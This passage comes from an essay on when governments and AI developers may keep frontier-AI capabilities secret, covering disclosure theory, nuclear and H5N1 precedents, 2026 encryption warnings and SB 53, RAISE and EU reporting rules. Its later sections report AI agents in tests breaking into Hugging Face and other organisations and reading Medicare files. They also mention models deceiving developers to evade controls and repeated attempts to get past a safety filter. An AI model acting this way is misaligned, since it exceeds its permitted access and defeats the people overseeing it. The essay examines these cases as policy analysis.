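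Sagar argues that closed committees don't solve the problem either. Members who discover an abuse can't go to the press as members of an ordinary committee can, because the committee would lose control of the secret. It therefore has to settle disagreements by a rule such as majority vote. A majority from the president's party may cover for him, and one from the rival party may leak whatever embarrasses him. Even if the members behave perfectly, citizens can't know it. Later disclosure also depends on the executive, which controls declassification, and a new administration can publish its predecessor's failures while hiding its own. A review in the Claremont Review of Books quotes Sagar's 2013 conclusion that the executive has a "stranglehold" on national security information, so there is little reason to expect lawmakers to lead in uncovering what a president has hidden. That leaves leaks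 to the press, which can expose abuses but usually break the law.

This is a strong objection to any scheme in which the public simply trusts a committee. Pozen's partial answer is that an official who ignores a legal duty to report breaks the law. The duty can't guarantee honesty, but it makes silence riskier for officials and gives legislators grounds to punish those they catch.

The objection also seems weaker for AI than for most military secrets, because the executive is rarely the only one who knows. The developer built the submarine-finding model and ran its own tests, so a legislature could question its engineers and compare their answers with the navy's. A competitor may build a model with the same ability within a year, and outsiders could then check whether the navy had exaggerated. A spy's report from a foreign capital has no second source like this. But if the executive tests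 the model in classified facilities with its own data, only the executive knows the results, and a developer that depends on government contracts may not want to contradict it.

### Can voters approve a secret in advance?

Even if overseers could check every secret, someone might still deny that a democratic state has any right to keep secrets from its citizens. Mokrosinska first rejects the suggestion that states have a right to privacy, as clubs and companies arguably do. Calling something private means it is nobody else's legitimate concern, but a government acts on its citizens' behalf and must answer to them. Similarly, a stockbroker who loses a client's savings can't refuse to explain the investments by calling them private.

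A right to secrecy is different because one person can give it to another. If you ask a friend to keep the plans for your birthday party from you, he may hide the letter describing them and you shouldn't go looking for it. Mokrosinska thinks citizens can give their government a similar right. Democratic decisions bind people because of the procedure that produced them, whatever each citizen thinks of their content. Citizens authorise the procedure and set limits on what it may produce, but they don't need to examine every resulting policy. If they can authorise policies without attending to their content, she argues, they can also authorise policies whose content the state hides from them.

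Mokrosinska's argument is a reply to Christopher Kutz, a legal philosopher who holds that citizens can't authorise what they know nothing about. It also seems to make second-order publicity unnecessary, and she says secret policies can have authority without it. But she relies on it again when she discusses accountability, because citizens gave their approval within limits and need some way to find out whether officials have kept to them. Her defence covers only shallow secrets. When a government marks a file as classified, people know they are meant to keep out and can demand to know why. They can't obey or challenge a restriction on a file they have never heard of. In practice, she and Thompson ask much the same of a government, although they disagree about why.

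The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, was a deep secret on which the survival of a democracy may have seemed to depend. Mokrosinska allows that its secrecy may have been justified but denies that this made it democratic. She compares it to breaking into someone's car to get an accident victim to hospital, which may be right but still wrongs the owner. This seems a better way to think about emergencies than pretending that the public consented. The American Philosophical Association's Blog of the APA (2026) adds that a government claiming emergency powers of secrecy must be able to name the principles that permit it to exceed its normal limits. Pozen suggests that a deep secret is less objectionable when there is a crisis, officials have clear authority to act, their aims are narrow and uncontroversial, disclosure would do great harm, and they admit what they did as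 fully and quickly as they can afterwards.

The weak point in advance approval is who interprets its limits. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018), Mokrosinska argues that political decisions determine what the right to know contains, so people have no right to information that decision-makers "authoritatively" withhold. This argument depends heavily on what counts as authoritative. If the officials who benefit from a secret also decide whether the voters' approval covers it, that approval doesn't limit what they can withhold.

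### When the category keeps changing

Voters can approve a kind of secret in advance only if they have some idea of what it might contain. Pozen describes a case in which they had none, the US government's radiation experiments on human subjects during the Second World War. Americans knew that they were at war and that the military would keep some of its methods secret, but the technology was so new, and the decision to test it on people so shocking, that this general knowledge gave them no real warning. Pozen also discusses the atomic bomb, which may or may not count as a deep secret depending on how broadly one describes it. Everyone expected the government to develop weapons, but hardly anyone outside the field could have expected a nuclear one. Pozen offers no general rule for choosing the description.

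This problem keeps recurring with frontier AI, since Anthropic alone had three successive Mythos models between February and the autumn of 2026. Suppose a legislature votes in January to let officials withhold findings about cyberattack and biological weapons, and the navy discovers the submarine-finding ability in May. If the law lists only those two fields, officials must either publish something dangerous or break the law. If it covers "any capability that threatens national security", they can withhold the finding, along with anything else a model turns out to be able to do. Neither the voters who approved such a law nor the legislators who wrote it would know what they had allowed officials to withhold.

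A fixed list of permitted secrets probably can't work under these conditions, but a list that officials must update in public might. The law could let them withhold an unlisted kind of finding for six months if they brief a cross-party committee within days and announce within a month that they have added a category. To keep the category on the list after six months, they would have to name it in public and win a vote. In the submarine case, citizens would read in June that there was one new military category, and by November that it concerned detecting naval vessels. Pozen mentions a similar and fairly modest reform, in which government departments would have to list the types of documents or plans they produce. Sweden goes further and keeps an official register of individual documents.

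Such a scheme has drawbacks. A foreign government would learn even from the June notice that something new had turned up, and if it had a frontier model, it might start looking. Sagar could reply that the executive would write the notice and could make it too vague to be useful. The vote offers some protection, because legislators can refuse to renew a category that nobody will explain to them, though they may get into the habit of renewing everything. For some capabilities, even the name of the category might be too dangerous to publish after six months. The government would then be asking for a deep secret and would need the kind of justification that Mokrosinska accepts for emergencies.

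The speed of AI development makes it easier to decide when some secrets should end. Once anyone can download a model that finds submarines, hiding that an older model could do so protects nobody. Such a secret could expire when a comparable model becomes public, which might happen long before the ten-year default for declassifying documents. Instructions for making a pathogen are different because they stay dangerous no matter how many models can produce them. Speed also makes disclosure after the fact less useful, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

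### Tests for democratic secrecy

A secret can be shallow without being democratic. The legal scholar Condon points to shallow secrets that conceal illegal government conduct, where people know that a file exists but don't know that it records a crime. *Secret Law* (2018) offers a rubric for judging whether a particular secret law is harmful or essentially benign, and a similar rubric is possible for secrets about AI. The tests below draw on Thompson, Pozen, Sagar and Mokrosinska. Notice is the first test because people who don't know that a secret exists can't apply the others.

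1. Do citizens know that somebody is withholding something, and roughly what kind of thing it is?
2. Did an elected body approve the power to withhold it after a public debate, and could the people who took part have foreseen this kind of capability?
3. Has a named official identified a specific harm that disclosure would cause, and would the hidden conduct be lawful if everyone knew about it?
4. Does anyone whose interests differ from those of the secret's keepers see all of it, and can that person get facts from a source the keepers don't control?
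5. Does that person find out while there is still time to change the decision?
6. Does the secrecy end on a date or at an event that someone other than the keepers can enforce?

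## What does publishing a dangerous capability give an adversary?

An official who wants to withhold a finding should be able to name the harm that publishing it would cause. This is easy for some findings, but for others the official can only say that almost any fact about a powerful AI model might help an adversary. That is often true, but it is rarely enough to decide whether to withhold the finding, because the adversary may already know the fact or defenders may have more use for it.

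### The case for saying nothing

Suppose an AI model can take over a pump that 4,000 water companies use, and the model's developer publishes its full results. An attacker can read them the same day and needs only one company whose pump hasn't been repaired. The manufacturer may need two months to write a repair, and some companies will take years to install it because they can't easily shut off the water supply or have nobody who looks after the software.

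Publication is also permanent. Officials who hide a harmless finding can publish it later, but nobody can recall instructions that strangers have copied. This gives officials a reason to wait when they don't know how dangerous a finding is. Protecting the people who would lose their water is also a large part of a government's job.

Frontier AI strengthens the argument. Someone who learned in 1990 that an attack was possible still had to find experts to work out how. A hostile government with its own frontier model could set thousands of copies to work on the problem the same night, and a one-line announcement might save it most of the effort of looking in the wrong places. Even a detail such as how long the original search took would help it decide how much to spend.

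Waiting to publish also has risks, which the arguments so far leave out. Water companies can't repair a flaw they haven't heard of. If an attacker finds it independently, the secrecy has only kept the victims from learning about it.

### When attackers gain more than defenders

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the legal scholar Peter Swire, offers a way to weigh these effects. It starts from two slogans that seem to contradict each other, the military's "loose lips sink ships" and computer security experts' "there is no security through obscurity." Swire thought that each was right under certain conditions, which depend on how much disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders.

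Secrecy makes sense when attackers would gain a lot from publication and defenders would gain little, as with the route of a military convoy, which the enemy can use and hardly anyone else can. If criminals are already using a software flaw, they learn nothing new when it is published, and everyone else can protect themselves. When both sides would gain a lot, as with banks' information about new kinds of fraud, it makes sense to share the information among defenders while trying to keep it from attackers. When neither side would gain much, secrecy is mostly a waste of effort.

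Swire also explained why secrecy tends to work less well for computers than for armies. A concealed pit may catch the first attacker, but the next one walks around it. The value of hiding a defence therefore depends on how well it works at first, how many attacks there will be, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they tell each other, and how quickly the defender can change the defence.

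How long a secret lasts depends heavily on how many times adversaries can probe it. Suppose an AI developer hides the workings of a filter that blocks dangerous requests, and each attempt to get past it has a 1% chance of exposing how it works. After one attempt, the secret is 99% likely to be intact. After 500 independent attempts by people who share what they learn, that probability falls to 0.99^500, or less than 1%. Users can make 500 attempts on a public chatbot in an afternoon. A foreign navy gets far fewer chances to test a guess about where submarines are, so hiding a model's ability to locate them could work for much longer.

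In a 2006 article, Swire added that whoever controls the information may have competitive as well as security reasons for hiding it. A manufacturer might conceal a flaw to avoid losing customers. His model can help us judge whether disclosure would improve security overall, but the person who decides may not care about the answer.

### Dangers that nobody can patch

Computer security researchers often practice coordinated disclosure, in which the finder of a flaw tells the manufacturer first and the public later. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe warned AI researchers against assuming that this practice would work as well in their field.

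They suggested asking whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, and whether they could understand and apply it. For defenders, the questions are how much effort they would put into finding a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread. With software, the answers often favor defenders. A company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines overnight, so publishing a flaw may be the quickest way to get rid of it.

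A published recipe for a dangerous virus is hard to defend against. Scientists may need months or years to develop a vaccine, if they can make one, and health services then have to vaccinate billions of people. Fraud that uses a cloned voice is also hard to defend against, because it exploits people's trust in the voices of their relatives. Shevlane and Dafoe thought that many misuses of AI would exploit social habits like this one.

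The pump falls somewhere in between. The manufacturer can in principle repair its software, but industrial equipment often stays in service for decades and its owners may never install an update. Encryption is also an awkward case, because engineers can replace a weak code with a stronger one but can't protect messages a spy has already copied. Anyone who learns to break the old code can read whatever copies they kept.

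Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers would have learned without publication, and that question has become more important since 2020. If three companies are within months of the same discovery, one company's silence delays attackers by only those months. That may be enough time to repair a web browser, but it would help little with repairing the pumps.

### What each kind of fact is worth

An attacker benefits to different degrees from knowing that something is possible, how strong it is, and how to do it. Knowing that it is possible mainly affects where people look. Suppose a foreign agency would have to spend $10 million searching for a way to break a code, and finding one would be worth $50 million. If the agency thinks there is a 10% chance that a way exists, the search is worth $5 million on average, so it doesn't search. If a rival then announces success and the agency raises its estimate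 to 90%, the search is worth $45 million, and the agency starts work.

If the agency had already put the chance at 60%, though, the search would have been worth $30 million to it and its staff would have started long ago. The announcement might make them hurry, but it wouldn't change what they were doing. So revealing that a capability exists does the most harm when nobody expected it. Disclosure is a real problem for something as odd as finding submarines from shipping data, but a much smaller one for finding software flaws, which every serious intelligence service already expects AI to do.

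The strength of a capability affects an attacker's planning. An attacker who reads that the pump attack works in seven trials out of ten knows that it is worth attempting, whereas at one in a thousand an attempt might draw attention and achieve nothing. Defenders also need the success rate to decide what to repair first, but a rough level gives them most of what they need. An exact figure, published with the conditions that raised or lowered it, begins to show the attacker how to improve.

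Publishing the method helps an adversary most because they no longer have to search for it. It also increases the number of possible attackers, because a teenager might be able to follow instructions for a difficult attack that only a few governments could rediscover from a hint.

These facts are hard to keep separate in practice. A research paper's title can reveal the approach, and a sudden change in one product can suggest where the weakness is. Anyone who decides to publish only that a capability exists has to consider what else will be visible at the same time.

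### What happened when governments tried

The American government faced this problem in August 1945, when the army released an official account of how the United States built the atomic bomb, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The Smyth Report, written by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth, described the physics, the organisation of the project and the general ways of producing the explosive material. It left out the engineering and the design of the implosion bomb, which squeezes plutonium until it explodes. Smyth wrote that citizens could make wise decisions about the weapon only if they were informed. The report also helped protect secrets, because it showed scientists what they could now discuss, and the army warned them not to go further.

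Soviet publishers soon printed a large Russian edition of the Smyth report, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. It's difficult to say how much the report helped, because Soviet spies had already supplied far more detailed information, including the implosion design, and the destruction of Hiroshima had shown that a bomb was possible. Some scientists wanted to share much more than Smyth had, among them Niels Bohr, who proposed an open world in which states would share such knowledge. Congress instead passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about making nuclear weapons secret as soon as it existed, whoever produced it, until the government released it. A similar law for AI would remove the present limit on classifying a company's tests of its own model, and it would also apply to a professor who made the same discovery at home.

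In 1979 the government used the nuclear law, by then revised, to try to stop a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced it together from unclassified sources and interviews, and he wanted to show that secrecy was preventing public debate about nuclear weapons. A federal judge blocked the article in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing it might lead to deaths, while wrongly blocking it would only restrict speech for a time. After a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with similar information in September, the government dropped the case and *The Progressive* published the article. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but few had the materials or the engineers to try. The lawsuit also brought the article far more attention than a small political magazine could have,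 and was a sign to readers that its contents were probably right.

In the late 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American government communications, worried that university research in cryptography would help foreign governments choose better codes. In 1981 a group of academics and officials recommended a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send papers to the agency before publication and were free to refuse any changes it requested. One member, George Davida, dissented. A few years earlier the government had put a secrecy order on an encryption device he had invented, and then withdrawn it. The voluntary scheme left most research in the open, and open research produced codes that later protected online banking and shopping. The NSA may well have lost access to some foreign messages as a result, but outsiders cannot count them.

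In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and the United States altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely spread between people. That December an American advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. But public health scientists wanted to know the mutations so that they could watch for them in wild viruses, and nobody had a system for deciding who would get the full papers. In March 2012, after seeing revised versions and new information about the risks, the board supported publishing both papers, voting 12 to 6 on the more disputed one. The journals published both in full that year.

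No known attack has followed from either paper. That is reassuring but weak evidence, since a disaster might be unlikely in any given decade and still not be worth the risk. The decision also came late. One of the researchers had described his result at a conference in September 2011, before the board gave any advice, so the board could only argue about the method.

### The encryption warnings of December 2026

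Fifteen years later, AI developers brought the US government a similar problem. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that take far too long to solve without a key. Engineers had been replacing older codes with post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers that could one day solve some of the old problems quickly. Then AI models began finding weaknesses in the mathematics.

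Two sets of findings came out within a week, and people often confused them. The less worrying set was Anthropic's research on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the newer codes. In November 2026 the company privately shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government, and rumours spread before it published anything. A timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, begins on 25 November, when the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain AI companies were withholding major cryptographic discoveries. On 29 November Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed, posted a paper's title as a hash, a scrambled string that nobody should be able to turn back into words. He had added no random characters, so people could test guesses against it, and by the next morning the title was public.

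Anthropic released the papers that evening. The main result was a method for attacking some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards, but it would need a quantum computer and would beat existing methods only for keys much larger than anyone uses. Independent cryptographers agreed that it fell far short of breaking the standards. The mathematician Elliot Glazer called the weeks of secrecy shameful and blamed them for a needless panic. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, put more of the blame on commentators who wouldn't wait for the papers. Both have a point. Anthropic needed time to have the work checked, but once dozens of people know that an alarming paper exists, the public hears about it before the reassuring details come out.

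The second set was still secret. On 2 December the NSA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption in current use. It said that this, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, was a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. It urged the operators of military and intelligence networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum codes. The same day, the NSA and two other American cybersecurity offices assessed in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to that encryption.

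Neither announcement named the affected systems or the companies. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the NSA's technical guidance listed several encryption methods to find and remove but did not describe any of them as broken. A US official told the Wall Street Journal that the warning concerned a different discovery from the one Anthropic had just published, in a report that the Hindustan Times ran as *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*.

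The two descriptions of the threat are compatible. A weakness can be serious for secrets that must last twenty years without letting anyone empty a bank account tomorrow. The NSA also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later. But denying an "immediate and widespread" threat leaves open one that is immediate for a few systems, or widespread but some years away, and readers could not tell which the agencies had in mind. Most news reports kept the NSA's reference to quantum computing, but *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed the "significant threat" to the AI companies' discoveries alone.

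Eight large technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, endorsed the upgrade that evening. Some outsiders evidently knew more than the public. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed, called the matter a big deal and said he couldn't yet give all the details, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on 3 December that other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, though they still advised businesses to move quickly.

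Two days later, in a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had always existed and had nothing to do with the lattice papers. The post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies said they had promptly told the government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also described the findings as no immediate threat to the public, omitting the words "and widespread" that the agencies had used. They still didn't say which codes were weak, how weak the codes were, or how and exactly when they had found the weaknesses.

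### Was the silence justified?

There is a strong case for withholding a method of breaking widely used encryption, because an adversary who got it today could use it for a long time. Engineers will need years to replace encryption across the internet, and no replacement can protect messages that someone has already stored.

The case for keeping the weaknesses' existence secret was weaker, and the government didn't rely on it for long. Any state with a capable model and good mathematicians was probably looking already, especially after a well-known computer scientist had publicly predicted what it would find. The agencies also couldn't quietly tell thousands of organisations to upgrade urgently, because they had to give some reason for the instruction.

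Whether to name the affected systems is harder to decide. A hospital can follow the government's advice without knowing which code is weak, because the remedy is always to move to the new standards. Secrecy therefore harms defenders less than it did with the pump, where a water company can't do anything without knowing which model is at risk. But few hospitals can replace everything at once, and without knowing where the weakness is, they can't tell whether to start with patient records or the system that checks software updates. They also have to trust that the change is urgent.

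Visible repairs may also reveal part of the secret. According to thezvi's timeline, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from one widely used type of code. That doesn't prove this type was affected, since companies had other reasons to replace it. But foreign intelligence services can read the announcement and draw their own conclusions. A small business probably won't, so after enough such repairs, secrecy may mainly keep the information from people who would never have attacked anything.

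The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so a weakness in widely used encryption is both a danger and an opportunity for it. There is no public evidence that the agency delayed its warning to exploit what it had learned. But because the companies withheld the discovery dates, outsiders can't work out how long the agency knew before it issued the warning. Exact dates might help an adversary a little, by suggesting which generation of model was good enough to find the weaknesses. The government could have disclosed only the season of discovery, or given legislators the dates in private.

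The companies defended their research as well as their silence. They cited Goldwasser's *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for the view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Cryptographers learn which codes to trust by watching experts fail to break them. This is a good reason to let the testing continue, but it weakens the case for keeping the results secret, because other cryptographers can't learn from attacks they never see. The independent group that reviewed the lattice papers asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems withstood the attacks and how much effort they had put in. Publishing failed attacks would also save adversaries some effort, but that seems less harmful than leaving engineers to guess which codes are strong.

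### Announcing the capability and restricting the model

Anthropic had handled an earlier danger differently. When it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it publicised the model's skill at attacking software and the test results behind that claim. It gave access to selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could look for flaws in software that much of the world depends on. It described some flaws that programmers had already repaired, including a 27-year-old one in the operating system OpenBSD, but kept the details of unrepaired ones private.

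Adversaries learned from the announcement that a model could do such work and roughly how well. They had probably expected this, because models had been improving quickly at programming. Defenders learned that they should prepare for many more repairs than usual, and some got a tool for making them. The announcement was also good advertising for Anthropic, so its openness about the model's strength doesn't prove that it would have been equally open about something embarrassing.

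Anthropic could publish much more in April than in December partly because programmers can usually repair software flaws one at a time, so each flaw had to stay secret only briefly. Weak mathematics takes much longer to replace. Anthropic could also restrict access to Mythos Preview, at least for a while, but no company can restrict access to a mathematical fact. Anyone with a good enough model may find the same weakness, and restricting one company's models only delays that. In December, Anthropic therefore had to rely on secrecy for protection that restricted access had provided in April.

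The comparison doesn't show that every release should be restricted as the April one was. Restricting access creates inequality, because a small software firm outside the chosen group had to wait for others to find the flaws in its products. It also works only while the developer has a lead, since it no longer protects anyone once a rival offers an equally capable model to everyone.

### What the security case covers

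The case for secrecy is strongest for methods. That case holds until most of the people at risk have had a fair chance to fix the weakness, or perhaps indefinitely if no fix exists, as with some pathogens. It also covers hints that would let a capable reader reconstruct the method, including an exact list of weak systems when the weakness is easy to find once someone knows where to look.

The case for secrecy only partly covers how strong a capability is. Precise success rates and the conditions behind them can guide an attacker, but officials will rarely be able to show that a rough level of capability does the same, and defenders can't plan without knowing that rough level. Keeping a capability's existence secret is justified only if adversaries don't expect it and could use the news before defenders could. The submarine example might meet both conditions for a while, but the encryption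 findings probably would not have, even before the rumours started.

Much of what governments and developers withhold falls outside these categories. An adversary can't break a code by learning who decided to delay a warning, which companies heard early, or what rules applied when an intelligence agency received the report. In 2017 the White House published the charter that agencies follow when they decide whether to report a software flaw to its maker or keep it for their own use. The agencies went on hiding particular flaws, and attackers learned nothing from the charter about where to find them.

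## What must AI developers tell the public, and what only the government?

California, New York and the European Union require large AI developers to publish some information and give other information to a public office in confidence. Developers can keep the rest to themselves. Legislators have attempted something similar to the White House, which could publish its rules for handling software flaws without exposing any particular flaw. Illinois also has a frontier safety law, SB 315.

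The first three sets of rules compare as follows. Their thresholds are based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, a rough proxy for its capability.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threshold | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Over 10^26 operations and revenue over $500 million | Over 10^25 operations; no revenue test |
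| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, while the European maximum is $600 million.

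### What California asks for

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires AI developers to publish two documents. The first is a "frontier AI framework", in which a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe and what it does to prevent one. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the company protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages the risks of using them internally. A company that makes a material change to its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

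The second document is a transparency report, due by the time the developer releases a new model. For a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue, the report covers little more than the release date, the languages, the intended uses and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The developer sets its own thresholds, and the law requires it to comply with what it wrote.

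Other reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. Every three months, a large developer sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal models, although the company may specify another "reasonable schedule". Frontier developers of any size must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. These reports are exempt from public-records requests. Because the state constitution protects access to official records, the legislators had to justify that exemption in the Act itself. They said the reports might contain information that could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. This comes close to Thompson's idea of second-order publicity, since an elected body openly created a category of secrets and explained why.

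Much information never reaches the public or the office because the Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. The term covers only a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

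In the earlier water pump example, the risk seems to fit the definition if the model attacks pumps on its own and enough of them fail at once. It seems not to fit if a criminal directs the model step by step, even though the same towns lose their water. The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed in December 2026 probably fall outside the definition as well, because finding a mathematical weakness isn't an attack. A company can still publish such findings, but SB 53 doesn't require it to.

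Two more exclusions concern the federal government. Its lawful activities don't count as catastrophic risks, and the Act doesn't apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A company that tested its model for the Pentagon under a contract forbidding disclosure could therefore leave the results out of its report. The Act doesn't require the company to tell California that such a contract exists.

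### How a national security redaction works

Even if the pump finding does belong in the transparency report, SB 53 lets the developer remove whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with other laws. The developer decides what to redact without any official's approval, even on national security grounds, and the conditions for classifying a document don't apply.

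In the published version, the developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It could write, "We removed the name of an industrial device and the success rate of one test, because the manufacturer hasn't repaired the flaw." If it can argue that even this would reveal the secret, "removed for national security" might be enough. The developer must keep the unredacted version for five years.

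Very few people can check whether the redactions are justified. The Act doesn't require the company to send the state the full version, so journalists can't request a copy from the state. Only the Attorney General can sue, on the ground that the published document doesn't comply with the law, and would first need some reason to suspect a violation. An employee might supply one, since the Act protects certain staff who report violations. In court, the company would presumably have to produce the original and show why each redaction was necessary, which would be a fairly strict test but may never happen.

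A developer may not need to redact anything. SB 53 requires large developers to publish only summaries of their results, and a summary can omit sensitive details without showing that anything is missing. "The model performed better than its predecessor against some industrial systems" could be accurate, and readers would not know to ask which systems. The Act does ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. But because readers can see a redaction, a company that openly redacts its results invites more questions than one that writes a bland summary.

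### What the state will tell the public

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must report each year to the Legislature and the governor on the incidents it has reviewed. The information must be anonymised and combined, so a reader might learn that developers reported four incidents, that three involved internal use and that nobody died, but not which companies reported them.

But so few companies train frontier models that a date or a short description could identify the company. The office may have to omit such details to keep the report anonymous, and it must also omit anything that would compromise trade secrets, public safety or national security. As a result, the report for some years might give the public little more than a number.

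The annual report doesn't cover the quarterly summaries about internal models, and the Act provides no public version of those summaries. A developer could therefore worry about a model for a year without any sign of it appearing in the state's published figures, as long as no incident occurred. Legislators may see somewhat more, because the Attorney General and the emergency office are allowed, though not required, to pass individual incident reports to them.

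### From the incident to the public

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, which can be well after it happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If SB 53 applied, a report to California was due by 4 August. OpenAI and two outside research groups published detailed reports on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack began.

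Some other cases took longer to become public. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April. By the time of the White House agreement in September, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access and Meta had disclosed that a model had reached beyond its environment during a test, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

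SB 53 may not have required a report on any of these. Three of its four kinds of critical incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. The Hugging Face attack happened during a test of hacking rather than deception, so whether it counts is open to dispute.

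An OpenAI agent's access to files from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is an even harder case for the law. Patients have good reason to want to know if a machine has read their medical records. But reading a file physically injures nobody and is unlikely to cause a billion dollars in damage, so SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report the access unless the agent had also deceived the company in the way the Act describes. The Act also doesn't entitle foreign governments to be told about intrusions into their systems. To find out, Australian officials would have had to rely on other laws, the company's goodwill or their own security staff.

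### How New York and Europe differ

As amended in 2026, New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports. The shorter deadline gives officials a better chance of acting during an incident, but first reports will often contain guesses that companies later have to correct.

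The European rules require developers to report more to the regulator. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold. Companies can sign the Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter give the Commission's AI Office a detailed report on each model by the time they put it on the market, covering the tests, the safeguards and the company's reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They publish a summary of the report only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks. The Act itself also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data.

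Under the Code, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harms. A breach can be reportable even if nobody was hurt, which is an improvement on California's definition.

European rules allow for secrecy in several ways. Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information they receive. Article 2 excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a system that both hospitals and an army use is still covered. The Code also allows redactions in a model report if national security law that binds the company requires them. If the US government classified a test result, an American company might therefore have to withhold it from the AI Office, and European officials would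 know no more about it than a Californian reading a redacted transparency report.

### What developers actually disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies publish about their models. Researchers at Stanford and other universities give each company one point for each of 100 items it discloses adequately. The items cover how the company built the model, what the model can do and what happens after release. In the December 2025 edition, the average score of 13 companies was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

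Part of the fall may have come about because the researchers had revised the indicators and added companies. The index is also a poor measure of danger. IBM earned its score for openness, but it doesn't make the models that governments worry about most, and a company could gain points by disclosing harmless facts while withholding one alarming test result. Still, these scores date from just before SB 53 took effect, and they suggest that companies disclose very different amounts when they can choose.

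The index focuses on models that companies offer to others. Models that stay inside the company are harder to learn about, partly because SB 53 doesn't require a public report until the developer "deploys" the model. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party for use, other than mainly to develop or evaluate it. Giving Claude Mythos 5 to a few trusted partners probably counts as deployment, but letting a thousand of the company's own researchers use it every day does not.

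The European Code asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including in building and testing other models. But Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies which facts about internal use a company should disclose. They propose a list of disclosures covering capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. Among other things, a company would state what share of the computing power it uses to run models goes to internal ones, and how long those models typically work without human steering (seconds, minutes, hours or days). It would also state what proportion of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and whether staff have tried to get a model to fool the systems that monitor it.

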